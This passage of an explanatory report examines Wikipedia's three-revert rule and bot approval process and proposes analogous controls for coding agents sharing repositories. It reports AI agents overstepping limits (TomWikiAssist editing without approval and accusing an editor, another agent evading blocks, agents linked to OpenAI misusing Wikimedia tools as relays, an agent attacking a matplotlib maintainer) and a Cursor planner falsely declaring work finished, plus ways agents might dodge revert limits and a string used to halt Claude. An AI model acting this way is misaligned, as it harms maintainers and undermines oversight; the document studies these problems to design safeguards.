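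The limit also applies per person, so opening a second account doesn't allow three more reverts. Enforcing this means finding out who is behind each account, and it gives people a reason to fake someone else's identity as well as to hide their own. In the same week as the "Race" dispute, a user called CheeseDreams appeared to be using a series of new accounts with slightly different names. Wikipedia can automatically block the internet address of a blocked user, but CheeseDreams had a dial-up connection and kept getting new addresses. Another account, Acidmonkey, also appeared to belong to CheeseDreams until an administrator consulted a developer and concluded that someone was more likely trying to frame CheeseDreams.

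Automatic blocking works better when a reliable list of addresses exists. There is no comparable list of people with two accounts, but there is a public list of addresses for Tor, a network that hides a user's address. English Wikipedia tries to keep Tor users from editing. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) reports that its administrators and bots issued 45,130 bans against Tor addresses between 2007 and 2018. Even so, 11,363 edits got through, but only 562 of them came after 2013, when software that reads Tor's list seems to have started working properly.

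### Whether the rule reduced edit warring

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the three-revert rule. The closest thing is a before-and-after comparison. *Temporal Analysis of the Wikigraph* (Buriol, Castillo and colleagues, 2006) measured double reverts, in which an editor answers one revert with another, as a share of all reverts. The share fell almost immediately from 7.8% to under 4% when Wikipedia introduced the rule in November 2004, then stayed below 5%.

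The share of reverts that were reverted in turn fell by half. Reverts as a share of all edits kept rising over the same years, which Buriol and colleagues thought might be due to vandalism.

The timing is the best evidence that the rule contributed to the drop, since gradual changes in who was editing wouldn't have produced a sudden one. But the researchers found reverts by searching edit comments for "revert" or "rv". Once administrators started counting reverts, anyone undoing an edit by hand had a reason to describe it as something else, and the study would have missed reverts described that way. The study also had no comparison group, such as another language edition without the rule.

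If the drop was real, blocks can't directly explain most of it. Two people can trade six reverts before anyone breaks the rule, and a double revert involves only two reverts. The rule would have had to make people more careful long before they reached the limit. That is plausible, because editors can also learn from a well-known limit that repeated reverting is unacceptable. The benefit would then have depended on editors knowing about the rule and caring about being blocked.

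Most of the edit wars that Chhabra and colleagues found were short, but that doesn't show whether the limit works. Perhaps most fights end before the limit matters, or perhaps it helps to keep them short. Editors haven't always followed the rule. DeDeo notes that the long runs of reverts on heavily edited pages probably broke it.

A block may also help by creating a pause. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) found that the more ordinary edits a page has had since its last revert, the less likely the next edit is to be a revert. A forced pause might help a page reach that calmer state, but pages may also go a long time without reverts because nobody is arguing about them.

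The evidence is better on what happens to editors after a block. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first temporary block for edit warring, personal attacks, harassment or disruptive editing. Within six months, administrators had blocked 38.5% of them again, and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. The paper's introduction puts reoffending at 18%, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. Just over half of the editors were eventually blocked again, half of those within 32 days, so about 26% of the whole group had been blocked again by then.

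Longer blocks made no apparent difference to reoffending, although more people left after them. Editors who thought their block was unfair reoffended more often, and those who apologised reoffended less often. Reoffending was also much lower when an administrator shortened the block after an appeal. These are correlations, and administrators presumably shorten blocks for people who seem likely to behave. The study also cannot show what the editors would have done without a block. Still, it does not support the idea that stricter punishment would make a revert limit work better, and it suggests that the lopsided quickpolls of 2004 were a bad way to enforce one.

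### Two bot conflicts under the same rule

Two of the bot conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker described involved 41 reverts each, but the three-revert rule applies to them very differently.

Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT together made 41 reverts on one article in four days. Two editors who each stay within three a day can make at most 24 in that time, so at least one of the bots must have broken the limit. At about ten reverts a day, it would have done so on the first day. A counter that alerted both operators then would have prevented most of the later reverts.

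Simply stopping the bots would have been less helpful. Cyberbot II moved first by deleting part of a reference, and AnomieBOT repaired it, so they were in the positions of A and B above. If both had obeyed the rule, AnomieBOT would have run out of reverts first, and the damaged reference would have stayed in the article. The exemption for vandalism wouldn't clearly have applied, since Cyberbot II's edits came from a bug rather than an intent to do harm.

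FrescoBot and Mathbot made their 41 reverts over two and a half years, so neither came near the four in a day that would break the rule. Even a limit of one revert a month each would seldom have stopped them, since together they averaged fewer than one and a half a month. Lowering the daily limit would not catch a conflict this slow, which can only be detected by tracking reverts over a longer period.

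The rule must also allow routine work. Counting reverts per page works well for redirects, since renaming an article causes only one revert on each redirect page. It works badly for the page where bots list suspected vandals and later clear the list. Even averaged over all sixteen years of Geiger and Halfaker's data, bots there reverted each other more than nine times a day, so a strict limit would probably have interrupted useful work repeatedly.

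### A revert limit for coding agents

No published experiment appears to have tested a revert limit on coding agents, so any design has to be inferred from Wikipedia's experience and from how agents overwrite each other's work in tests. A repository could enforce the limit automatically, as one Wikipedia editor wanted in 2004, because its server can check every change before accepting it.

Suppose that agents working for two principals, P and Q, disagree about a setting:

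```
09:00  original     timeout = 30
09:10  P's agent    timeout = 60
09:25  Q's agent    timeout = 30    exact return to 09:00
09:40  P's agent    timeout = 60    exact return to 09:10
09:55  Q's agent    timeout = 45    overwrites P's value again
```

Under Wikipedia's rule this could continue for several more rounds. For agents, one reversal per principal is probably enough. By 09:40 each side has rejected the other's version once, and anyone is unlikely to learn anything new from another round. The server would hold the change at 09:55 and ask a person to decide. The right limit could well be two, and comparing limits of one and two on ParallACT's alternating tasks would take little effort.

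A 24-hour window makes little sense for agents. It suits people, who go to bed and may feel differently in the morning, but an agent could use up its allowance in a few minutes and then wait for the next day's. The count should instead run until someone settles the dispute, or for a long fixed period such as 180 days. That would catch a conflict like the one between FrescoBot and Mathbot at its third reversal.

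Counting reverts per developer instead of per agent stops anyone from evading the limit by starting more copies of an agent. But Wikipedia doesn't count reverts of one's own edits, and if the same exemption applied to all of a developer's agents as a group, two of them could undo each other's changes forever without any of these reverts counting toward the limit. The server should count these loops separately and report them to the developer, who has the authority to end them.

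Limits on repeated undoing should exempt an agent that quickly undoes its own change. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) found that when newcomers to Wikipedia reverted themselves, half did so within a minute and 83% within ten minutes. When someone else reverted them, the median time to the revert was 105 minutes. Quick self-reverts are mostly people fixing their own mistakes, and an agent that backs out a change after a failed test is doing much the same.

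The obvious way to evade the limit is to work through a second account or a colleague's agents. An organisation can make this harder by tying every agent to a verified employee or customer, but a project that accepts changes from strangers has the same problem as Wikipedia. The server should also identify the principal by the account that logged in, not the author's name on a commit, since Git lets anyone type any name there. Otherwise one principal could use up another's allowance, much as somebody apparently tried to get CheeseDreams into trouble.

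Git already computes a checksum for each stored version of a file, so a server can detect an exact return to an earlier version with almost no extra work. This method fails if anything else in the file has changed since then, so the server would also have to compare the disputed lines or function separately. An agent could still avoid detection by adding a space or renaming a variable. Running a standard formatter before the comparison removes the spacing differences but not the new names.

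Some files return to earlier states for good reasons. A team may switch a feature off every weekend, and a build program may produce the same output file repeatedly. These files are like the Wikipedia page where bots list vandals. The project should list them in advance as exceptions, and agents shouldn't be able to add to the list.

**Counting overwrites.** At 09:55 in the example, Q's agent chose a new value, so a check for exact returns to an earlier one would have missed the change. ParallACT counts a change as an overwrite if it removes at least half of another agent's new lines, and that measure would have caught this one. An agent could also game a fixed threshold by removing 40% of the lines today and the rest tomorrow, but the server can prevent this by adding up the removals.

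False alarms are the bigger difficulty. A developer who reorganises a file may replace most of what others wrote there without disagreeing with any of it. Overwrites should therefore count as a conflict only when each side replaces the other's version of the same code. A single large replacement might still justify notifying the earlier author.

The server should accept an emergency rollback even after the revert limit is reached, but hold any attempt to resubmit the undone change until somebody has altered or approved it. Suppose a new release stops customers from paying, and an engineer's agent restores the previous version. Another agent, still trying to complete its original task, then resubmits the faulty change. If the limit treated both agents alike, it might block a second rollback while customers still couldn't pay.

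People invoke Wikipedia's vandalism exemption for edits that are not vandalism, and agents in ParallACT similarly misjudged each other's work. An agent's own statement that a change is broken therefore shouldn't be enough to exempt a rollback from the limit. The exemption should require a named person's approval or a failed test that the agent could not have edited. Even a justified rollback can break other code, so the server should run the full tests on the restored version where time allows.

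When a dispute is handed to people, the server has to leave some version in place until they decide. Keeping the latest version favors whoever made the first edit, as Wikipedia's rule does. Restoring the version from before the dispute lets anyone who dislikes a change suspend it by reverting until the limit is reached. The pre-dispute version is probably the safer default if it passes the tests and somebody decides within hours rather than weeks. The server needs to lock only the disputed lines, so other work on the file can continue.

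The person deciding the dispute should have authority over both principals and no part in the dispute. As an administrator, 172 could remove the block on his own account, and a developer with full rights over a repository could switch off a revert limit just as easily. The server should give the person deciding both versions, the test results and the request each agent was working from, as well as the count.

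## Bot approval and the duties of bot operators

A revert limit takes effect only after two parties have started undoing each other's work, whereas Wikipedia's rules for bots apply earlier. On English Wikipedia, a committee must consider what a bot will do before anyone may run it on articles, and the person who runs it remains responsible for its edits.

### From request to approval

Addbot, which removed the old language links in 2013, was approved easily. According to Geiger and Halfaker, its operator, Adam Shoreland, filed a request on 14 February with the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteer committee that decides which bot tasks may run. It was his 32nd task request for the same account. He specified which links the program would remove and how it would find them. The group discussed the plan and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also got approval from other language editions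 and kept a public page showing where and when the bot would operate.

A new operator should expect closer questioning. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a request normally goes through these steps:

1. The operator posts a public request stating what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will check its edits. The request should link to discussions in which other editors supported the task.
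2. Committee members and other editors comment and ask questions.
3. A committee member approves a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. The committee approves the task, declines it or extends the trial.
5. If the committee approves, an editor with authority over account rights marks the account as a bot, which hides its edits from the default list of recent changes.

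Hiding bot edits keeps thousands of routine changes from making everyone else's hard to find, but it also means fewer people look at the bot edits. Reviewing bots beforehand partly makes up for this.

Each bot has its own account, with a name that makes clear it is a bot and a user page that identifies the operator. Approval covers a particular task. The operator can fix bugs without asking again, but a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles would need new approval to remove deleted files.

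The committee rarely approves some kinds of work. A bot shouldn't correct spelling without supervision, because its operator can't foresee every unusual name or quotation that looks like a mistake. Bots also shouldn't usually make cosmetic edits, which change a page's source text but nothing readers see. FrescoBot's shortening of Mathbot's links would probably count as cosmetic under the present policy. Anyone who objects to such an edit should contact the operator instead of reverting it, since the revert would be cosmetic too. Moving language links to Wikidata addressed a large source of bot reverts, and the policy now directs bots to add the links there instead of in English articles.

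### An operator's duties after approval

Operators must make sure that their bots leave informative edit summaries. They must also repair any damage and answer complaints promptly and civilly. They have to answer complaints on Wikipedia or a related site, because a GitHub page requires a separate account and email can reveal who is writing.

By custom, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and it should run more slowly if the work isn't urgent. Even 20 a minute adds up to 28,800 edits a day. By comparison, Addbot's reverts of other bots averaged about five a minute over three weeks. The policy's more useful requirement is that most bots run slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary. A repository could do the same by limiting how many pull requests each principal has open, based on how many its reviewers can read.

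Editors can tag a page to keep bots away, but the tag works only on bots programmed to look for it. The policy suggests that operators include this feature but doesn't require it. Mathbot's developer, who wanted other bots to make an exception for the mathematics index, therefore couldn't have relied on a tag.

If a bot goes wrong, editors normally tell its operator. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page. When neither works, or the matter is urgent, any administrator can block the bot. Administrators can also block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its task. Editors can also ask for a review of the bot's approval, which may lead to withdrawal or new conditions. The committee has no power over the operator's behaviour, so complaints about that go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures.

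A bot's rights also depend on its operator. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, and the bot normally loses those powers as soon as the operator does. If a bot and its operator have both been inactive for two years, the bot's approvals expire.

### Whether approval reduced conflict

Conflict between bots was rare on the editions that Geiger and Halfaker studied, but it's hard to know how much approval contributed to that. Dozens of language editions have an approval process, generally modelled on the English one, and a stricter global process covers many small editions that have none of their own. This makes it hard to find an edition where anyone could run a bot freely and compare it cleanly with the others. A before-and-after comparison on English Wikipedia wouldn't help much either, because the approvals group has existed in some form since 2004 and only the encyclopedia's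 first few years came before it.

A review of one bot's plan can easily miss a conflict that depends on what another bot does. A trial would have caught Cyberbot II's deletion of references only if the bug that caused it already existed during the trial. RussBot and Cydebot clashed because an administrator forgot to remove a redirect, and this happened long after any review of either program could have helped.

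The duty to answer complaints probably did more. Once editors noticed a conflict between two bots, they could find the operators, who could change their programs. Editors had resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. But even a responsive operator can't fix a problem that nobody reports, which is why the conflict between FrescoBot and Mathbot could continue for over two years.

Wikipedia keeps its closed requests, so researchers could test the review by counting how often a committee member, a commenter or a trial exposed a clash with an existing bot. The edit histories can't provide that number, because a conflict that the committee prevented leaves no reverts.

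### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, administrators had to apply the bot policy to an AI agent. The account, TomWikiAssist, ran on Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act by itself. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, had told it to edit Wikipedia. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" among its articles. According to the agent, it chose the articles and published its changes without human approval.

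Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. When they raised this, the agent disclosed that it was an AI. ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer known on Wikipedia as Chaotic Enby, then blocked it for breaking the rules on bots. Much of the press coverage came later in March, after English Wikipedia had adopted a stricter guideline on AI-written text, so it's easy to confuse the block with the guideline change.

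| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | A new guideline tells editors not to generate whole articles with language models |
| First week of March 2026 | TomWikiAssist starts editing, according to the newsletter The Wikipedian |
| 6 March | Volunteers flag its writing |
| Between 6 and 12 March | Lebleu blocks the account as an unapproved bot |
| 12 March | The agent publishes a blog post that mentions the block |
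| 20 March | A broader guideline prohibits using language models to write or rewrite article text |

Willison (2025) quotes the November guideline, and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) gives the date of the March one. The exact day of the block is uncertain, and so is how long the agent had been editing. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it started only days before volunteers flagged it, but the agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks".

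The reported votes on the March guideline are easier to reconcile. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) and Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* both give the result as 40 to 2. The guideline still lets editors use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing and to help with translation. Beutler Ink says TomWikiAssist was not the reason for the guideline, although Lebleu, who proposed it, had agents in mind as well as people.

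The agent was blocked under the bot policy, so nobody had to judge the quality of the articles. The agent maintained that its edits were accurate and cited sources, but admitted that it had never applied for approval. An administrator can check whether an agent applied for approval much more quickly than they can assess several articles.

But somebody first has to realise that the account is a bot. TomWikiAssist edited at about a human pace, but its prose revealed that it was a bot. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was ignoring warnings and routing its connection through home internet addresses. Administrators blocked that account too, but a less conspicuous agent might have avoided a block for longer.

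Editors also tried to stop TomWikiAssist by posting a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding. According to The Wikipedian, the string worked the first time but failed several days later, and code records on GitHub suggested that the operator had changed the agent's program in between. Gizmodo mentions only the failure. The agent then used its discussion page, the one page it could still edit, to accuse the editor of harassment, and lost access to that page too.

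Wikipedia enforces blocks on its own servers, so an operator can't disable one by changing the bot. Repository maintainers should stop agents in the same way, by withdrawing the credentials they use to log in. An instruction to stop in a file the agent reads is much weaker.

After the block, the agent wrote about the dispute on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Jacobs later told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" it write about the experience. Readers of the posts could not have known how much of the protest was his idea.

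The agent had also published what it claimed was its operator's full name. Wikipedia strictly limits revealing people's identities, and editors couldn't immediately tell whether the name was right. Maintainers of a shared repository shouldn't rely only on an agent's own claim about who is responsible for it.

### Edits by agents linked to OpenAI

TomWikiAssist's operator eventually answered questions. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation described a case with no such operator to consult, in which it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI ran. According to the Foundation's statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the edits weren't on pages general readers see. The Foundation published a list of them.

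Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool as a relay for fetching data from other websites. English Wikipedia's bot policy exempts small numbers of test edits on test pages from approval, but that exemption is for testing bots, not for accessing other sites.

Agents also tried to use Etherpad, a note-taking tool the Foundation hosts, as a relay, but failed. Others made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) identifies the affected service as the Wikidata Query Service. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or used its sites to coordinate. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

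The reports don't describe agents undoing anyone's work, so none of this amounts to an edit war. It does expose a weakness in the approval process, which depends on operators applying. The Foundation began investigating only after reports of similar incidents elsewhere, and the investigation took considerable effort. It now wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so owners can choose how the agents use their sites.

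### Identifying an agent in a repository

A repository may contain even less reliable information about who did what. Suppose that Ana's agent makes a change and Git stores this record:

```
Author: Ana <ana@example.com>

Shorten the timeout to 10 seconds

Co-authored-by: Coding Agent <agent@example.com>
```

Git doesn't verify either name. The last line is also optional, so its absence tells a reviewer nothing. Other evidence helps a little:

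| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name and email | What someone entered in Git's settings | Who made the change |
| A line naming an agent | That someone or some program disclosed an agent | Whether the disclosure is accurate |
| A valid digital signature | That the signer had a particular private key | Whether a person or an agent used the key |
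| The account that opened the pull request | Whose login the hosting site accepted | Whether that person read the change |

If the agent works through Ana's account and has her key, its changes can look exactly like hers. A separate account for the agent, linked to Ana's, would let people tell their changes apart.

Wikipedia's researchers are considering tags that would disclose how AI contributed to an edit (Bayer, 2026, *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement*). Reviewers could use these tags to decide what kind of mistakes to look for, but they would still need to know who had asked for the change.

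On Wikipedia, a bot that takes requests from several people and edits from its own account must verify who requested each edit, in a way that is hard to fake, and publicly name that person. The person must also know enough to judge whether the edit is acceptable. An agent that serves a whole team could follow the same rule. The system that receives the request should add the name, so that the agent can't give the wrong one.

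Open-source projects have been writing their own rules, mostly for the people who use agents. In April 2026, the developers of the website for OpenStreetMap, a map edited by volunteers, discussed how to handle low-effort AI pull requests. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) wrote that he had considered being stricter about pull requests that failed the automatic tests, but when he checked the data, he found that most AI pull requests passed. He also doubted that careless contributors would read a policy.

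That September, a contributor to Bitcoin Core raised a related problem in *Add AI policy* (2026), a discussion about revising an existing policy for people. The contributor suggested a separate file of guidance for agents, because the rules a user had read might not be available to the user's coding tool. Such a file could prevent honest mistakes, but it couldn't show reviewers which proposals came from agents or force an agent to obey.

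Even when maintainers know they're dealing with an agent, they control only their own repository. A report collected in Ground News' *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) briefly describes how, early in 2026, an agent attacked the reputation of a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, after the project rejected its code. The report doesn't establish how much of this the agent's principal directed. As with TomWikiAssist, refusing the contribution kept it out of the project but didn't prevent the agent from continuing elsewhere. This is partly why maintainers need to be able to reach the principal.

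### Approving an agent without a fixed task

Shoreland could tell the committee exactly what Addbot would do, but Jacobs could hardly have done the same for TomWikiAssist. Jacobs told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. If a committee had approved a goal this broad, it would have approved almost any edit.

Libera.Chat, an online chat network, assumes in its policy that a language model could take any action allowed by its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools (Libera.Chat, *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026*, 2026). Bots also need permission from a channel's operators before they join.

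A repository could approve agents on the same assumption, by deciding what access each one gets. An agent that can only propose changes to the documentation needs little vetting, but one that can edit the tests or write directly to the main version needs much more, probably similar to what Wikipedia requires for bots with administrator powers. The project would no longer have to predict every task, but it would have to enforce the limits itself. Libera.Chat found that people kept connecting forbidden agents, and several emails from those people suggested they thought the policy didn't cover their software.

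Trials would also have to change, because Wikipedia's trial shows only whether one bot performs its task correctly. In the ParallACT experiments, even agents that almost always met their own requirements often produced code that failed when combined. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of these failures. A better trial would run the new agent alongside those already in the repository and test their combined code.

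The project should repeat the trial when the principal changes the model or the agent's standing instructions, because either can affect the agent's behaviour even if its permissions stay the same. Repeating the full trial after every small change would take a lot of work, so a short set of joint tasks may have to be enough. These recommendations are inferences from Wikipedia and experiments on coordination, and the trials may not be worth the effort for agents with very limited access.

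Someone also has to respond when an agent causes trouble overnight. On Wikipedia, a complaint can often wait until the bot's operator wakes up, and an administrator can block the bot if the problem is urgent. An agent in a repository may produce far more work than a Wikipedia bot before its operator responds. The project could require a named contact for each agent and automatically suspend the agent if a serious complaint gets no reply within an hour. Any maintainer should be able to suspend the agent sooner. An agent's access should also end when its principal's does, so that an employee's agents don't keep working after she leaves the company.

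All this is easier for a company than for a public project, which would drive away some of the contributors it wants if it demanded proof of identity. A public project can still refuse agents that don't disclose a principal, but it won't detect all of them. Its main protection against the ones it misses is careful code review before merging.

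## Reserving and dividing work before editing starts

Two agents approved to work in a repository can still start rewriting the same function at the same time, because approval doesn't determine what each one should work on. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem and have only mild ways of dealing with it.

### Notices and topic groups on Wikipedia

An editor who expects to spend an afternoon rewriting an article can put an "in use" notice at the top to ask others not to edit the page until the notice is removed. The editor should remove it between sessions, and anyone else may remove it once the page has gone several hours without an edit. For a longer rewrite that others are welcome to help with, the editor can use an "under construction" notice.

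Neither notice prevents anyone from editing the page. When two people edit at once, Wikipedia combines their changes if it can. Otherwise, whoever publishes second has to resolve the conflict by hand. The "in use" notice helps considerate editors avoid such conflicts, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to block the rewrite.

Wikipedia also has WikiProjects, groups of volunteers interested in a subject such as medicine or military history. They keep lists of articles that need work, rate articles by quality and importance, and sometimes split a large job among their members. However, a WikiProject can't order anyone to do a task or reserve an article for its members, who have no more say over the text than anybody else. It can't exempt its subject from site-wide rules either, so the mathematics editors who wanted other bots to leave Mathbot's index alone had to argue for it.

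Nobody appears to have measured whether the notices or the WikiProjects reduce edit warring. They probably do more to prevent accidental clashes and duplicated effort than to stop edit wars, since they work only on people willing to cooperate. Agents that share a principal should be willing to cooperate. A repository can also go further than Wikipedia does, because its software can refuse an edit.

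### Two agents and one file

Suppose that in the file `orders.py`, the function `total()` adds up an order and `receipt()` prints it. Agent A has to add discount codes, which means changing `total()`. Agent B has to show the tax on receipts, which means changing `receipt()`. Twenty minutes in, B discovers that `total()` doesn't report the tax separately, so B needs to change `total()` too.

The simplest arrangement is a lock, which gives one agent sole use of the file until it lets go:

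```
09:00  A locks orders.py
09:01  B asks for orders.py and has to wait
09:40  A merges its change and releases the lock
09:41  B locks orders.py and starts from A's version
10:20  B merges its change and releases the lock
```

Nothing clashes, but B sits idle for forty minutes, half of which it could safely have spent on `receipt()`. If A crashes at 09:10, B waits forever, so locks usually expire. But A may only be slow, and may write to the file after B has taken over. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses a standard remedy from database engineering. Each new lock gets a higher number than the last, and the system refuses any write that carries an old number.

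Alternatively, each agent can declare what it intends to change, and a program can compare these declarations, called claims, before any agent writes. In Nikolaev's system, an agent lists the parts it will definitely change and, separately, the parts it might change, and the system keeps other agents out of only the definite ones.

```
09:00  A claims total()
09:01  B claims receipt() and lists total() as a possibility
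       The definite claims don't overlap, so both start
09:21  B asks for total(), and the program refuses because A has it
09:40  A merges its change, which frees total()
09:41  B updates its copy, gets total() and carries on
10:00  B merges its change
```

B finishes twenty minutes sooner than it did with the lock, but only because it guessed at 09:01 that it might need `total()`. If B had left `total()` off the list, Nikolaev's program would have blocked the edit even with A out of the way.

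A planner is an agent that divides up the work before anyone starts:

```
09:00  The planner reads both requests and the code
09:05  It tells A to add discount codes and make total() report tax
       It gives B a job in a different file
09:45  A merges its change
09:46  The planner tells B to show the tax in receipt()
```

Now B never needs to edit `total()`. The planner could also have given both changes to A. Either way, the planner had to notice the overlap at 09:05, which B would otherwise have discovered at 09:21, and both agents had to follow its instructions.

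### What happened when agents managed their own locks

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first tried coordinating its coding agents with locks, as Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. Agents of equal status read a shared file to see what the others were doing, picked a task and updated the file. A lock on the file was supposed to keep two agents from taking the same task, but agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three would have. Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three and adds that better prompts didn't help.

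The lock here covered only the task list, not the code. Updating a list takes a fraction of a second, so no agent needed to wait long. The delays came from relying on the agents to take and release the lock themselves. A database can instead find a free task and mark it as taken in one step, so the agent has no lock to forget to release. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents that claimed their tasks this way.

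Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check at each save, which Nielsen and LaLiberte had proposed for web pages. The check was simpler and broke less often, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went a long time without progress. A working list of who is doing what doesn't give any agent a reason to take on difficult tasks.

Locks worked better in the Anthropic experiment that Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one of the files, and the other agent had to choose a different task.

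This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests to choose from. Then the agents tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one giant task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini solved this by changing the test. The new test compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an existing reliable compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the bug wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, the test compiled more of those files with GCC until it had narrowed down which ones caused the failure. Claims had been useless before this because there was no way to divide the work, but now each agent had its own bug to fix in its own files.

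Copies of one model may need to claim tasks more than people do, because they tend to make the same choice. A group of people looking at a list of bugs would probably spread out a little without being asked. In an experiment where 30 agents started building a game at the same time, Anthropic found that 18 of them named their Git branch "mvp-game-loop".

A repository that makes agents wait for a file should notify them when the file is free, so that they have no reason to keep asking. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

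### Tests of claims

Claims should improve on locks because they let agents work at the same time whenever their plans don't overlap. In Nikolaev's first test, which used six pairs of features from *CooperBench*, both features worked in all six pairs when the agents had to claim everything in advance, and in four when they took turns. The result seemed promising, but Nikolaev acknowledged that six pairs are too few to show a difference between the two methods.

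A month later, Nikolaev's second *Claim Plane* paper (2026) reported a larger test with 30 pairs, half of which *CooperBench* labels as conflicting. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the claims, and a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the code. Each pair ran three times under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Both features worked | Agents had to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel, no claims | 23.3% | 0% |
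| All possible changes claimed in advance | 50.0% | 96.7% |
| Claims extended during the work | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always one after the other | 50.0% | 100% |

Claiming everything in advance more than doubled the success rate, and the whole gain came from the conflicting pairs, where success rose from 6.7% to 60%. But it worked by making nearly every pair take turns, including in 42 of the 45 runs that had no conflict to avoid. A plain queue did just as well for about 2.5 cents a run, compared with 9.2 cents for claiming, including the cost of writing the claims.

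The flexible version, shown in the `orders.py` example, was much better at telling which pairs conflicted. It made the agents take turns in 67% of the conflicting runs and only 13% of the others. But it did more harm than the conflicts it was meant to prevent. It stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something outside its claim, and success on the pairs without a conflict fell from 40% to 11%.

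Of the 46 blocked edits, 45 were in a file the agent had already listed, but outside the passage it had claimed. Fifteen were within ten lines of that passage. Claiming larger areas would avoid most of these blocks, but would also create more overlaps and push the system back towards a queue. Nikolaev proposes letting an agent apply to enlarge its claim when it finds a legitimate reason, which seems the obvious next step but remains untested.

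The 30 pairs came from only seven tasks, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The test was also easier than real work in one respect, because it pointed the agents to the parts of the code that the reference solutions had changed.

*ATM* (Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that share a single folder. Each agent submits a proposed change instead of editing the shared files itself. A program then works out which functions or passages the change affects and what other code it relies on. The program can let two changes go ahead together, combine them, put them in order, or hold one back if it can't determine whether they are compatible. It also checks that the file still matches the version the agent started from. A separate component, the "steward", then makes the edit.

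In the `orders.py` example, ATM could combine A's change to `total()` with B's first change to `receipt()`. B's later change to `total()` would have to wait or go through another check. Huang tested ATM on 20 constructed scenarios and some cases from actual use, and claims only that it is workable, not that it beats other methods. ATM doesn't cover agents that work in separate copies of a repository and send pull requests, which is how strangers usually contribute to open-source projects. Nikolaev's guarantee has a similar gap, because it holds only if every edit goes through the system that checks the claims.

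### Planners and workers

After the trouble with locks, Cursor gave its agents different jobs, which took several attempts to get right. In one version, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, and the project moved only as fast as the slowest worker. In another, one agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged it. It became so overloaded that it went idle at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

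In the version Cursor settled on, a top-level planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a sub-planner, which can do the same. Each worker takes a single task, finishes it in its own copy of the repository and sends back a report, without communicating with other workers. Cursor ran this system for a week to build a web browser, and it peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour.

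Lin wrote in January that hundreds of workers were pushing changes to one branch "with minimal conflicts", and that they could handle the conflicts themselves. But in July, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin wrote that workers are bad at resolving conflicts and tend either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. Two planners would also build the same thing in different places without knowing it, or would know about each other and keep changing the same files back and forth, which is an edit war even though the system had one owner and one goal.

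Cursor made several changes in response:

- Planners write their design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers back to the document. When two decisions contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents. Recording each decision once is much what Wikidata did for language links.
- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts for both sides.
- Workers can report a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new changes to it while an outside agent splits it up.

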